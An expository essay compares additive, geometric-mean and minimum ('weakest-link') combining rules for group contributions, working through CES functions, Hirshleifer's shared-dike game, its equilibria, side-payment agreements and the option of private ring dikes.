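# Weakest-link complementarity in cooperation: geometric-mean and additive synergy compared

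## How contributions combine, and what one low contributor does

In some joint work, the smallest contribution limits or eliminates the gain that the whole group makes by working together. This is called weakest-link complementarity, and additive work lacks it. If one of five people handing out leaflets stays at home, the campaign still hands out four-fifths of its leaflets. But if the same five organise a conference and the one in charge of the hall never books it, the work on speakers, budget and catering is wasted. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study both kinds of work, usually by using a formula to turn individual efforts into a joint result and then asking what self-interested participants would do. The choice of formula matters a lot, because several different ones are called "weakest link". They give the same result when one person does nothing, but very different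 results when one person does a little.

Each of the five people on the project chooses a *contribution*, the effort or resource that person puts into the joint activity. Person i's contribution is a_i, and N is the number of people. In this example, contributions are measured in hours per week, from 0 to 10. Contributing has a *cost*, which the contributor alone bears whether or not the project succeeds. *Synergy*, or the group premium, is the value the five produce together beyond what they would have produced separately. A person's *payoff* is her own output plus her share of the premium, minus her cost.

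A *defector* is someone who contributes less than the others. A *quitter* is a defector who contributes zero, and a *shirker* is a defector who contributes more than zero. We distinguish the two because their effects in the formulas are very different.

Game theory's usual prediction for such a group is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only her own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for the group. Everyone contributing nothing can be an equilibrium, because one person who starts work on a conference that the other four have abandoned spends effort and gets nothing back. An equilibrium in which everyone contributes nothing for this reason is a *collapse equilibrium*. The *cooperation gap* is the payoff at the best joint outcome minus the payoff at a stated equilibrium, so if each member could earn 30 and earns 18, the gap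 is 12 per member. The equilibrium has to be stated because one game can have several, each with its own gap.

### Five combining rules

A *combining rule* is the function that turns all the contributions into one joint result. Five of them matter here:

- **Sum:** a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N
- **Arithmetic mean:** (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N) / N
- **Geometric mean:** (a_1 × a_2 × … × a_N)^(1/N), the N-th root of the product
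- **Plain product:** a_1 × a_2 × … × a_N
- **Minimum:** the smallest of the a_i

*Additive synergy* is a premium proportional to the sum or arithmetic mean of contributions. *Geometric-mean synergy* is a premium proportional to their geometric mean. In the strict weakest-link case, the premium depends only on the smallest contribution. The textbook example is economist Jack Hirshleifer's dike, which protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch.

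The geometric mean is the least familiar of the five as a description of teamwork. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, adopted it for a model of rival firms that run a venture together because they wanted a premium that disappears if any partner contributes nothing, and they wanted lopsided contributions to yield less than balanced ones. For two partners contributing a total of 10, the geometric mean is 5 if they contribute 5 and 5, 3 if they contribute 9 and 1, and 0 if they contribute 10 and 0. The minimum also has both properties, and Pant and Yu list it as the choice for settings where synergy depends on the lowest contribution.

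The geometric mean of five contributions is the fifth root of their product, so the two scale differently. If all five people double their hours, the geometric mean doubles and the product increases 32-fold. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies the geometric mean by 60 and the product by 777,600,000, so the product makes sense only as a share of its value at full contribution.

### One family, from the average to the minimum

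The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are three settings of a single formula:

M_ρ = ((1/N) Σ a_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each contribution to the power ρ, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/ρ. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It entered economics in a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow on how far capital can replace labour (Biddle 2020, *The Origins of the CES Production Function*).

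At ρ = 1 the powers have no effect, so the formula is the arithmetic mean. At ρ = 0 the formula is undefined because it contains 1/ρ, but it has a limit as ρ approaches 0. Bergstrom (2015) derives that limit in his *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* by taking logarithms. The logarithm of M_ρ is ln((1/N) Σ a_i^ρ) divided by ρ. As ρ approaches 0, the numerator and denominator both go to zero, so L'Hôpital's rule lets us find the limit from the ratio of their derivatives with respect to ρ. The limit is the average of the logarithms of the contributions, and its exponential is the geometric mean.

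At the other end of the family, as ρ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the smallest contribution, m. Factoring out m gives m × ((1/N) Σ (a_i/m)^ρ)^(1/ρ). Terms with a_i larger than m go to 0, and those with a_i equal to m stay at 1, so the average approaches a positive constant. The outer exponent 1/ρ goes to 0, so the factor multiplying m goes to 1.

Lowering ρ lowers the result, as Bergstrom notes, unless all contributions are equal, in which case every ρ gives the same result. So ρ sets how much a group loses when contributions are uneven. If ρ is negative and someone contributes nothing, the formula would require raising zero to a negative power, so by convention the result is zero.

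The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses the same parameter in economic terms. Suppose a manager buys hours from two team members at the lowest total cost, and the first member's hourly rate rises by 1 per cent relative to the second's. σ is the percentage by which the ratio of the second member's hours to the first's then rises. For the CES family, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Under the arithmetic mean σ is infinite, because the two members' hours are interchangeable and the manager buys only the cheaper ones. Under the geometric mean it is 1. Under the minimum it is 0, because unequal hours are partly wasted, whatever they cost.

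In a group with a defector, substitution determines whether the others can make up the shortfall. Suppose four people want a joint result of 10 and the fifth gives only 1 hour. Under the arithmetic mean, the four need to give 12.25 hours each. Under the geometric mean, they need about 17.8 hours each, which is much harder but still possible. Under the minimum, no amount of extra work helps. If the fifth gives zero, the four can still reach 10 under the arithmetic mean by giving 12.5 hours each, but extra work no longer helps under the geometric mean either.

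Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, extended this family from factories to voluntary contributions. They call the cases between the strict minimum and a plain sum "weaker link". There is some evidence that these intermediate cases are realistic. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), found that a team's citation impact is typically near the harmonic mean of its members' individual indices. The harmonic mean is the family member at ρ = −1, between the geometric mean and the minimum. Two coauthors with indices of 10 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 5.5 and a harmonic mean of about 1.8. The finding places real teams of scientists and inventors well away from the additive end, but it is at best suggestive about effort, because it concerns track records rather than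 hours and because they also report that people tend to team up with others of similar impact.

### One low contributor

In the table below, four members each give 10 hours and the fifth gives 0, 1, 5 or 9. The last column shows a group of 50 in which 49 members each give 10 hours and one gives 1. If everyone gave 10 hours, the three means and the minimum would all equal 10, and the sum would be 50 in the small group and 500 in the large one.

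| Combining rule | Fifth gives 0 | Fifth gives 1 | Fifth gives 5 | Fifth gives 9 | 50 members, one gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 41 | 45 | 49 | 491 |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 | 8.2 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Plain product, share of full | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

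The first column is the one that gives geometric-mean synergy its reputation. A quitter takes away a fifth of the arithmetic mean and all of the geometric mean. In Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a software platform for training learning agents in games that mix cooperation with rivalry, the wording is that "a single defector destroys the multilateral premium for all agents". For a quitter that is exactly right, and group size offers no protection: one zero among fifty has the same effect as one zero among five. (What each member produces alone survives. Only the premium goes.)

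The weakest-link description is wrong for the geometric mean when a member gives little but not nothing. If one member gives 1 hour and the others give 10, 63 per cent of the premium remains in a group of five and 95 per cent in a group of fifty. In general, if one member of a group of N gives a fraction s of what everyone else gives, the geometric mean keeps a fraction s^(1/N) of its full value. For any s above zero, that fraction approaches 1 as N grows. The minimum and the plain product both keep the fraction s, however large the group, but they differ when a second person shirks. With two members at 1 hour, the minimum is still 1, the product drops from 10 per cent of its full value to 1 per cent, and the geometric mean in a group of five falls to about 4.

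Under the geometric mean, one member of a pair has to drop to a quarter of the partner's contribution to halve the premium. In a group of five, one member has to drop to one thirty-second of what the others give, or about 19 minutes a week if they each work 10 hours. In a group of fifty, the fraction is 1 divided by 2^50, or roughly thirty trillionths of a second a week. A member of that group who works one second a week leaves about 81 per cent of the premium intact, so "weakest link" is a poor name for the rule in a large group. Whether the premium collapses depends on whether anyone can contribute exactly nothing, so a modeller who uses the geometric mean has to decide what zero represents. A colleague who answers one email a month contributes more than zero hours, but one who controls an indispensable task and leaves it undone may well contribute zero in the relevant sense, regardless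 of the hours recorded.

A larger group dilutes the damage only when there is a lone shirker. If the proportion of shirkers stays the same as the group grows, the damage stays the same too. When everyone else contributes 10 hours, ten members contributing 1 hour each in a group of fifty give a geometric mean of 6.3 hours, the same as one such member in a group of five.

A shirker lowers the geometric mean in two ways, by reducing total effort and by making contributions uneven. When the fifth member gives 1 hour instead of 10, the group's total falls from 50 hours to 41. Spread evenly, 41 hours would be 8.2 each, for a geometric mean of 8.2. The drop from 10 to 8.2 therefore comes from the missing effort and also occurs under additive synergy. The further drop from 8.2 to 6.3 comes from unevenness and occurs only under the complementary rules.

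That second loss is tiny for small lapses. In the column where the fifth member gives 9 hours, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all round to 9.8. They are so close because, starting from equal contributions, every member of the CES family with a finite ρ falls at the same initial rate, 1/N of an hour of joint result for each hour withheld. Only the minimum immediately falls by a full hour for each hour withheld. Geometric-mean synergy thus offers almost no extra protection against people who withhold a little of their share, and whether a "weakest-link" rule disciplines them depends on which rule it is.

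The effect of extra effort also depends on how contributions are combined. Under the arithmetic mean, an extra hour adds 1/N to the joint result, whatever the others do. Under the geometric mean, a small increase in effort raises the joint result, per hour, by the current joint result divided by the product of N and the member's own contribution. This rate is high for a member who contributes far less than the others, but zero for members who contribute while a colleague gives nothing. If only one member gives nothing, that member's first hour raises the joint result in the table from 0 to 6.3. Under the minimum, an extra hour raises the joint result only if the member who gives it is the sole lowest contributor.

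In this family, a quitter reduces the result to zero only once ρ falls to 0. For ρ between 0 and 1, a fraction (1 − 1/N)^(1/ρ) of the full result remains. In a group of five, that is 64 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and about 11 per cent at ρ = 0.1. In a group of fifty, 82 per cent remains even at ρ = 0.1. A small error in estimating ρ near zero can therefore change the predicted loss from mild to complete, and the change is more abrupt in larger groups.

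Elasticity of substitution does not determine how much one low contributor reduces a group's output. The plain product and the geometric mean both have an elasticity of 1, yet in a group of fifty, one member dropping to a tenth of full effort lowers the product by 90 per cent and the geometric mean by about 5 per cent. The two rules differ in returns to scale. Multiplying all fifty contributions by ten raises the geometric mean by a factor of 10 and the product by a factor of 10^50.

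These distinctions disappear if members can contribute only nothing or the full amount. The geometric mean, the product as a share of its maximum, and the minimum then all give the full benefit if everyone contributes and nothing otherwise. Many models and experiments offer only this choice, "cooperate" or "defect". Their results hold for all three rules, so they cannot show which rule a real group follows. They also contain no shirkers, because no one can contribute a partial amount.

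### Sums and means are on different scales

The sum is N times the arithmetic mean, which can distort a comparison between additive and geometric-mean synergy if both premiums have the same weight, γ. The documentation of Coopetition-Gym compares γ × sum with γ × geometric mean in this way when it sets its own rule against an additive alternative. With five members contributing 10 hours each and γ = 0.5, the additive premium is 25 and the geometric premium is 5. If one member stops contributing, the additive premium falls to 20 and the geometric premium falls to 0.

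The quitter destroys 5 units of value under both rules. The two losses are equal for any group size, because each is γ times the quitter's former contribution. The geometric rule loses its entire premium while the additive rule loses only a fifth, because the geometric premium was one-fifth as large to begin with. Part of this contrast comes from the structure of the rules and part from the factor N, and the raw comparison doesn't separate them.

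The same problem affects incentives. When everyone contributes equally, an extra hour from one member adds γ to the premium under the sum but γ/N under the geometric mean, which is a fifth as much in a group of five and a fiftieth as much in a group of fifty. If simulated agents contribute less under γ × geometric mean, the reason may be this smaller return rather than fear that someone will quit.

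One of Pant and Yu's arguments in that passage does hold when the scale changes. They point out that a single agent's contribution can dominate a sum but not a geometric mean. If one member contributes 100,000 hours and the other four contribute 1 hour each, the arithmetic mean is about 20,000 hours and the geometric mean is 10 hours.

Leaving 1/N out of the CES formula can cause a similar error. The 1/N in front of the summation sign keeps the joint result of five contributions of 10 at 10 for every ρ. Cornes and Hartley instead give each contributor a weight, and in one of their examples every weight is 1. This doesn't affect the limit they are calculating, because they take ρ toward minus infinity, where the extra factor N^(1/ρ) goes to 1. Near ρ = 0, however, the factor would badly distort the result. At ρ = 0.1, with weights of 1, five contributions of 10 combine to nearly 98 million.

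Comparing γ × arithmetic mean with γ × geometric mean isolates the effect of how contributions are combined, because the two premiums are equal when everyone contributes equally and respond equally to a first small lapse. The online guide to the platform, *Value Creation & Complementarity*, lists the arithmetic mean among the alternatives, with the note that it "tolerates defection". With γ = 0.5 and five members contributing 10 hours each, both premiums start at 5. If one member contributes nothing, the additive premium falls to 4 and the geometric premium to 0. If that member contributes 1 hour instead, the premiums are 4.1 and about 3.2.

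## A shared dike: equilibria under three combining rules

In Hirshleifer's 1983 example, a dike surrounds a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander owns a piece of the shore and decides how high to build there, and a rising sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. Economists soon saw the same rule in a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, in the defence of a military front and in orchestras. Brooks lists these cases in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* to criticize them.

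The minimum overstates how much most dikes depend on their lowest stretch. A low stretch may let in some water without flooding the whole island, and a good stretch next to it still keeps some water out. Richard Cornes softened the rule in a 1993 paper on dyke maintenance, and Cornes and Hartley built on it. Under their "weaker link" rule, an extra unit from a low contributor does considerably more good than one from a high contributor. The geometric mean fits this description, since an extra inch on one owner's stretch adds twice as much protection as an extra inch on a neighbour's stretch that is twice as high.

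### Solving the dike

Suppose the island has five owners. The contribution a_i is now the height of owner i's stretch in feet, and G(a) is the resulting level of protection. Each foot of protection is worth b = 10 to every owner. Building to height a_i costs its owner c·a_i²/2, with c = 1. The cost rises with the square of the height because a dike twice as high also has to be about twice as wide, and so takes four times as much earth. Each owner's payoff is

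b·G(a) − c·a_i²/2

If all five owners build to the same height a, each gets 10a − a²/2, which is largest at a = b/c = 10, where the payoff is 100 − 50 = 50. Unequal heights can't raise the combined payoff. Under the arithmetic mean, the combined payoff is the sum of five terms of the form 10a_i − a_i²/2, each of which is largest at 10. The geometric mean and the minimum never exceed the arithmetic mean, and they match it when heights are equal, so the joint optimum is the same under all three rules.

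Under the arithmetic mean, when one owner adds a foot, protection rises by a fifth of a foot. This is worth 2 to her and 10 to the five owners together. At height a_i the next foot costs her about a_i, so she stops at b/(Nc) = 2, whatever her neighbours do. The only equilibrium is therefore for every owner to build 2 feet. Each gets 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves a cooperation gap of 32.

Under the geometric mean, extra height adds protection at the rate G/(N·a_i), so an owner stops adding height when b·G/(N·a_i) = c·a_i, or c·a_i² = b·G/N. Since b·G/N is the same for every owner, all heights are equal in any equilibrium with positive heights. G then equals a_i, and the condition reduces to a_i = b/(Nc). The equilibrium height is again 2 feet, with a payoff of 18 and a gap of 32.

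There is also a collapse equilibrium, in which nobody builds, everyone gets 0 and the gap is 50.

Under the minimum rule, every common height from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium. Suppose all five stretches stand at height m. An owner who builds higher pays more and gains nothing. An owner who builds slightly lower loses protection worth 10 per foot and saves m per foot, so neither change helps as long as m is at most 10. Everyone prefers the higher equilibria, though whether real groups reach them is a question for experiments. At a common height m, the gap is (10 − m)²/2.

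| Rule and equilibrium | Height | Payoff per owner | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| Geometric mean, positive equilibrium | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| Geometric mean, collapse equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Minimum, best equilibrium | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Minimum, worst equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 50 |

So replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean does not reduce free-riding. It keeps the old equilibrium and adds a worse one. Complementarity changes an owner's incentive only when heights are unequal, and identical owners end up with equal heights. The same holds for every CES rule with a finite ρ, since each has a marginal effect of 1/N when heights are equal.

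For both means, the gap at the positive equilibrium is (b²/2c)(1 − 1/N)². It is 12.5 for two owners, 32 for five and about 48 for fifty, when each owner builds about two and a half inches. The minimum's range from 0 to 10 doesn't depend on the number of owners.

In a textbook that Brooks quotes, Jack and David Hirshleifer write that weakest-link goods, unlike ordinary public goods, have "at least some likelihood of attaining the efficient solution" through voluntary effort. This is true for the minimum but false for the geometric mean, though people call both weakest-link rules.

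Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, mentions another way to soften the minimum, which helps show where the difference comes from. The heights are ranked from lowest to highest and added with weights that get smaller as the rank rises. Equal weights give the sum, and a weight of 1 on the lowest with 0 on the rest gives the minimum. Suppose the weights for five owners are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If all start at a common height, an owner who builds lower loses 0.4 feet of protection per foot because hers becomes the lowest section, while an owner who builds higher gains only 0.05 because hers becomes the highest. She therefore has no reason to move from any common height between 0.5 and 4 feet.

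This rule has a range of equilibria, some of them better than 2 feet. It has no collapse equilibrium, because an owner who builds alone still gets a little protection. The kink at equal heights allows cooperation above 2 feet, because going lower loses more protection than going higher adds. Collapse is possible when one owner building nothing leaves everyone with no protection. The minimum has both features, but the geometric mean has only the second.

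### How the dike collapses

The collapse equilibrium of the geometric mean is fragile. An owner's *best reply* is the height that pays her most, given what the others have built. If P is the geometric mean of the other four heights, protection is a_i^(1/5) × P^(4/5). Setting her marginal gain equal to her marginal cost gives

a_i = 2^(5/9) × P^(4/9)

or, for any b, c and N, a_i = (b/(Nc))^(N/(2N−1)) × P^((N−1)/(2N−1)).

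If everyone makes her best reply to the others in each round, the dike returns to 2 feet from any positive starting heights. When all five stretches start at 0.01 feet, they rise to 0.19, 0.70, 1.26, 1.63 and 1.82 feet in successive rounds. When they start at the optimum of 10 feet, they fall to 4.1, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the largest distance from 2 feet shrinks each round to at most four-ninths of its previous value, even if the heights start out unequal. The fraction is below a half for a group of any size.

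The outcome differs when a contribution is exactly zero. Suppose one owner has built nothing and the other four have built something. The owner at zero gains by starting, because even an inch would make the dike provide some protection. But the other four currently get no protection from what they build, so each would do best to stop. If all five act at once, she builds while they stop, and in the next round she stops too. If she acts first, everyone recovers. If two owners are at zero, neither can restore any protection alone, so no one has a reason to build.

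Fear that someone will contribute zero also lowers contributions, though by itself it doesn't bring them all the way to zero. Suppose each owner thinks that every other stretch has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing completely. The chance that all four others hold is 0.9^4, or 66 per cent. Her expected return falls in that proportion, and the positive equilibrium drops from 2 feet to 1.3. Under the arithmetic mean it would stay at 2, because her own work adds the same amount whether or not a neighbour's stretch fails. In a group of fifty, the chance that the other 49 all hold is 0.6 per cent, and the same fear cuts contributions to almost nothing. Under the geometric mean, a single low contribution matters less in a large group, but someone is also much more likely to give exactly zero.

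The recovery from tiny heights depends on the cost function too. With quadratic costs the first inch is almost free. Other contributions cost the same for every unit, such as hours spent patrolling the dike. Let the cost be c·a_i, with a cap of 10 hours per owner. An owner's marginal gain is (b/N) × (P/a_i)^((N−1)/N), and setting it equal to c gives the best reply

a_i = (b/(Nc))^(N/(N−1)) × P

up to the cap. Each owner now gives a fixed multiple of what the others give. With five owners and c = 1, the multiple is 2.4 if b = 10, so contributions climb to the cap from any positive start. If b = 4, the multiple is 0.76. Contributions that start at 10 hours fall to 7.6, 5.7 and 4.3, and after ten rounds they are down to about 0.6. Nobody ever has to choose zero for the patrol to wither away.

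Under the geometric mean, owners contribute in equilibrium only if b exceeds Nc. The arithmetic mean has the same threshold, since an hour of work is worth b/N to the owner who gives it. When b is between c and Nc, the group would do best if everyone contributed up to the cap, but self-interested owners contribute nothing under either mean. In the example with b = 4, this leaves each owner 30 worse off than if everyone contributed up to the cap. Under the minimum, any common level up to the cap is an equilibrium whenever b exceeds c.

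Owners can avoid the collapse by building in turn, with each seeing what the earlier ones built. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) repeats Hirshleifer's point that, under the minimum rule, contributors who move this way reach the best equilibrium. The first owner builds to 10 because she knows that the others will match her.

Visible turns help less under the geometric mean. If two owners with the same quadratic cost as before choose at the same moment, each builds 5 feet and gets 37.5. If one goes first, she builds 6.2 feet because she knows a higher wall on her side will lead the other owner to build higher too. The second owner then builds 5.4 feet. The first gets 38.5 and the second 43.3. Both gain, and zero is no longer an equilibrium outcome, but they are still far from the optimum, where each builds 10 feet and gets 50. Under the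 arithmetic mean, going first changes nothing.

### A selfish owner among cooperators

Suppose the five owners have agreed to build 10 feet each. Four have already built, and the fifth considers breaking the agreement. With P = 10, the best-reply formula gives about 4.1 feet under the geometric mean. If she builds only that much, protection falls from 10 to 8.4, but she saves most of her costs and her payoff rises from 50 to about 75.

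| Rule | Selfish best reply | Shirker's payoff | Each other owner's payoff | Quitter's payoff | Each other owner's payoff if she quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 82 | 34 | 80 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 4.1 | 75 | 34 | 0 | −50 |
| Minimum | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The geometric mean restrains her somewhat, since she builds twice as high as she would under the arithmetic mean. But her neighbours lose about 16 each under either mean, because her stretch, although higher under the geometric mean, also matters more. The owners' combined payoff falls from 250 to 218 under the arithmetic mean and to about 210 under the geometric mean.

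In both cases, roughly 84 per cent of the protection survives. An owner who quit would destroy all of it, but she would get 0 instead of 75, and each of the others would lose 100. A selfish owner therefore won't quit while the others are building. Under the geometric mean, self-interest alone only reduces the premium, which disappears if an owner can't build, wants to hurt the others, or is convinced that somebody else will contribute nothing.

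This does not appear in models that allow only full contribution or none. Brooks reproduces the Hirshleifers' textbook game, in which two players each receive 2 if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. Both contributing is an equilibrium, and so is neither contributing. The five owners' dike gives the same pattern under the geometric mean if the only heights available are 0 and 10 feet. If the others build, an owner who can't choose 4.1 feet builds too, because she gets 50 for building and 0 for quitting. The joint optimum is then an equilibrium, but only because the modeller has removed the height she would have preferred. Under the arithmetic mean the same restriction makes things worse, since an owner's 10 feet bring her 20 and cost her 50, so she builds nothing.

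The all-or-nothing version also requires each owner to be confident in the others. She builds only if she thinks the probability that all four others will build is more than one half. If their choices are independent and equally likely, each must have at least an 84 per cent chance of building.

### From the weaker link to the minimum

The positive equilibrium stays at 2 feet for every finite ρ, but the minimum, which is the limit of the same family, has equilibria up to 10 feet. Cornes and Hartley study how equilibria change as the combining rule approaches that limit. In their model, each person divides a fixed income between private consumption and a public good, and a CES function combines the contributions. They prove that the game has a unique equilibrium when the function is concave.

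Under the simple sum, people who see more of the public good provided feel richer and cut their own gifts. With a negative ρ, higher provision also makes each person's own gift more productive, which encourages giving. If ρ is low enough, this second effect is larger and gifts rise together.

Cornes and Hartley then let ρ go to minus infinity and find that the unique equilibrium approaches one of the minimum's many equilibria, but not the best one. Identical people stop where each of them values another unit of the public good at N units of private consumption, while at the best equilibrium they would go on until they valued it at one. In the dike, that condition gives 2 feet. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, each person has income w and utility x^α·G, where x is private consumption. The limit is w/(αN + 1), and the best equilibrium is w/(α + 1). With an income of 10, α = 1 and five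 people, these are about 1.7 and 5. The limit falls towards zero as the group grows.

This is a reason to doubt that a group will end up at the top of the range when the combining rule is only close to the minimum. If the lowest stretch matters most but the others still matter slightly, in theory the group ends up at the low equilibrium. Good equilibria require an exact kink, which a real dike may not have. But a very negative ρ produces something close to a kink. If all owners build to 9 feet, each owner's best reply is only slightly below 9, so selfish adjustment would lower the dike very slowly, and owners who build in whole feet or ignore small gains might not lower their stretches at all.

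The uniqueness theorem covers only equilibria in which the group provides something. When ρ is negative, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, note that such an equilibrium exists whenever the elasticity of substitution is 1 or lower, and add "which we ignore". Ignoring it is reasonable if the group is already working together, but much less so if the question is whether the group will ever start.

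### Owners who want different heights

So far the owners have been identical. Now suppose there are two, with the same costs as before, but one has a beach hut and values protection at 2 per foot, while the other has a town and values it at 18.

Under the minimum rule, the hut owner won't build above 2 feet and the town owner would go up to 18, so every common height from 0 to 2 feet is an equilibrium. In the 1985 correction, Hirshleifer draws this case with two reaction curves, which show each person's best reply to the other. The curves overlap along the diagonal up to the height where the less interested party stops, and Hirshleifer puts the equilibrium there. Between 2 and 18 feet, the two owners' preferred heights, one can gain only at the other's expense. The efficient height lies inside that range. Here it is 10 feet, where the hut owner gets −30 and the town owner 130, compared with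 2 and 34 at 2 feet.

The same arithmetic applies to computer security and other kinds of reliability. Cornes and Hartley mention that Hal Varian used the weakest-link model to study these in 2004. If a system fails whenever any maintainer neglects a part, and the maintainers' benefits and costs differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the ceiling for everyone. More enthusiasm from the others doesn't raise it, but making the job easier for that maintainer helps them all.

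Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, find something similar when people know their own costs but not those of others. If even one player becomes likely to have lower costs, everyone benefits. Private information also weakens the case for optimism about the minimum. Their related paper, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, shows that even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, although the players are identical before they learn their costs. An owner who could cheaply build to 10 feet has to allow for the chance that a neighbour has high costs and builds lower, which would waste the extra height.

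#### Should one owner have most of the benefit?

The economist Mancur Olson suggested earlier that inequality is good for projects like this, because someone who receives most of the benefit has a strong reason to get the work done even if everyone else free-rides. Ray and colleagues test how far this argument depends on the combining rule. In their model, members put effort into a joint project at a constant cost per unit. Output is a CES function of their efforts, with diminishing returns, and each member receives a fixed share of it. They ask which division of the shares gives the largest total payoff.

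Whether equal shares are best depends on the elasticity of substitution between efforts. At an elasticity of 2 or below, they are best, and any transfer from a larger share to a smaller one raises the total, provided the larger share remains at least as large as the other. The geometric mean, with an elasticity of 1, is well within this range. Above 2, equal shares are no longer best for some group sizes. In the simulations, giving everything to one person becomes best only at elasticities of roughly 3 or more, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Olson's argument therefore holds only if efforts are very easy to substitute for each other.

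Rising marginal costs strengthen the case for equality, because they raise the total cost when one person does all the work. Ray and colleagues show how to convert a convex cost into an equivalent change in the elasticity. With the dike's quadratic cost, this conversion puts even the arithmetic mean exactly at the threshold of 2, so equal benefits are best for the dike under every rule from the arithmetic mean downwards.

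The loss from inequality still differs a lot between the three rules. If both owners' values are 10, their combined payoff in equilibrium is 75 under either mean and 100 at the best equilibrium of the minimum. With values of 18 and 2, it falls to 59 under the arithmetic mean, 45 under the geometric mean and 36 under the minimum.

Real waterworks provide some evidence for this. Ray and colleagues cite several studies of irrigation schemes in developing countries which find that more unequal landholdings tend to reduce overall maintenance, even though the larger landowners put in more effort. This correlation could have other causes, but it is what the model predicts when one farmer's clean channel is of little use next to another farmer's blocked one. Dagnelie's *Inequality and a Repeated Joint Project* extends the argument to projects that go on indefinitely. Unequal shares make cooperation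 harder to sustain there too, because members must be more patient.

#### Agreements and side payments

The town owner could pay the hut owner to build. Going from 2 feet to 10 costs the hut owner 32 and gains the town owner 96, so any payment between those two figures leaves both better off. Caparrós and Finus work out when such agreements are stable under the minimum rule. They are concerned with international problems such as epidemics, money laundering and species whose habitat crosses borders.

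In their model, each country first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the contribution that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. They find that identical countries gain nothing from an agreement, because the best equilibrium under the minimum rule is already the joint optimum. If countries differ and can't pay each other, no agreement that raises the common level is stable, since the least interested member is always better off outside. With payments, some agreement that raises the level is always stable, though it may not include every country.

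Whether the agreement can include every owner depends on how their interests differ. In each row below, the five owners' benefits per foot add up to 50, so the efficient height is always 10 feet. The last column is the sum of what each owner would lose by leaving the agreement, counting gains as negative. If the total is positive, payments between members can keep them all in the agreement.

| Benefits per foot | Best height without agreement | Combined gain from agreeing on 10 feet | Net loss from leaving |
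|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 2 | 160 | −27.5 |
| 8, 10.5, 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 8 | 10 | −1.7 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 18 | 8 | 10 | +10 |

In the first row, the reluctant owner gets −30 inside the agreement and 2 outside, so she needs a payment of 32. The other four would gain enormously if she joined, but each would rather let the other three pay her, so they free-ride on the payments instead of on the dike. If one of the four left, the remaining members would lower the dike only to 9.5 feet, and the one who left would lose only about 1.1.

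In the third row, one owner cares far more than the rest. If she left, the dike would drop to 8 feet and she would lose 18. Each of the other four would gain 2 by leaving, so she can pay them a total of 8 to stay and still be better off than if she left.

Caparrós and Finus borrow the name "paradox of cooperation" for this pattern: the differences that make an agreement stable tend to go with small gains from having one. The middle row shows that this is only a tendency, as they also note. Its gain is the same as in the third row, yet the agreement of all five is unstable. The gain depends on how far below the efficient height the least interested owner builds, whereas stability also depends on whether the strong interest is concentrated in one owner or spread over several.

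The paradox is also less discouraging than it sounds. The stable agreement in the third row adds little because the owners were already getting 240 of a possible 250 without it, compared with 90 in the first row.

The claim that identical owners need no agreement depends on players reaching the best equilibrium under the minimum rule, which Caparrós and Finus assume in most of their analysis. Near the end, they instead suppose that larger groups fall further short of that equilibrium and that an agreement counts as one player. The only stable agreement then includes everyone, and it leaves its members better off. Each of the five identical owners would gain 32 from it if they would otherwise have settled at 2 feet.

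### A wall around one's own land

Brooks rejects the premise that an owner's protection must depend on her neighbours' stretches of the dike, because any owner on Anarchia is free to build a dike around all of her own land, including the inland side.

Brooks's island is a square divided into an eastern and a western half. Each half's shoreline is as long as two sides of the square, and the inland boundary between the halves is one side long. A private ring dike around one half therefore costs 1.5 times as much as a dike of the same height along that half's shoreline.

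In the two-owner dike, each owner gets a benefit of 10 per foot and now has this option as well. The ring costs 0.75·a² instead of 0.5·a², so an owner who relies on nobody builds it to 6.7 feet and gets 33.3. That is less than the 50 she would get at the joint optimum, but she can count on it. She would never accept a common height that gives her less than 33.3, which rules out every equilibrium under the minimum rule below about 4.2 feet, including the collapse equilibrium.

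The option matters even more when interests differ. The town owner, with a benefit of 18 per foot, builds a 12-foot ring and gets 108. The hut owner can use the inland wall for free, builds 2 feet of shore and gets 2. Together they get 110, compared with 36 at the best equilibrium without a ring and 100 from cooperating on a dike of equal height all round. Brooks reaches the same conclusion with demand curves: separate provision can beat a collective scheme that forces everyone to have the same amount. When it doesn't, part of the reason for cooperating is that a shared dike takes four side-lengths of wall instead of five.

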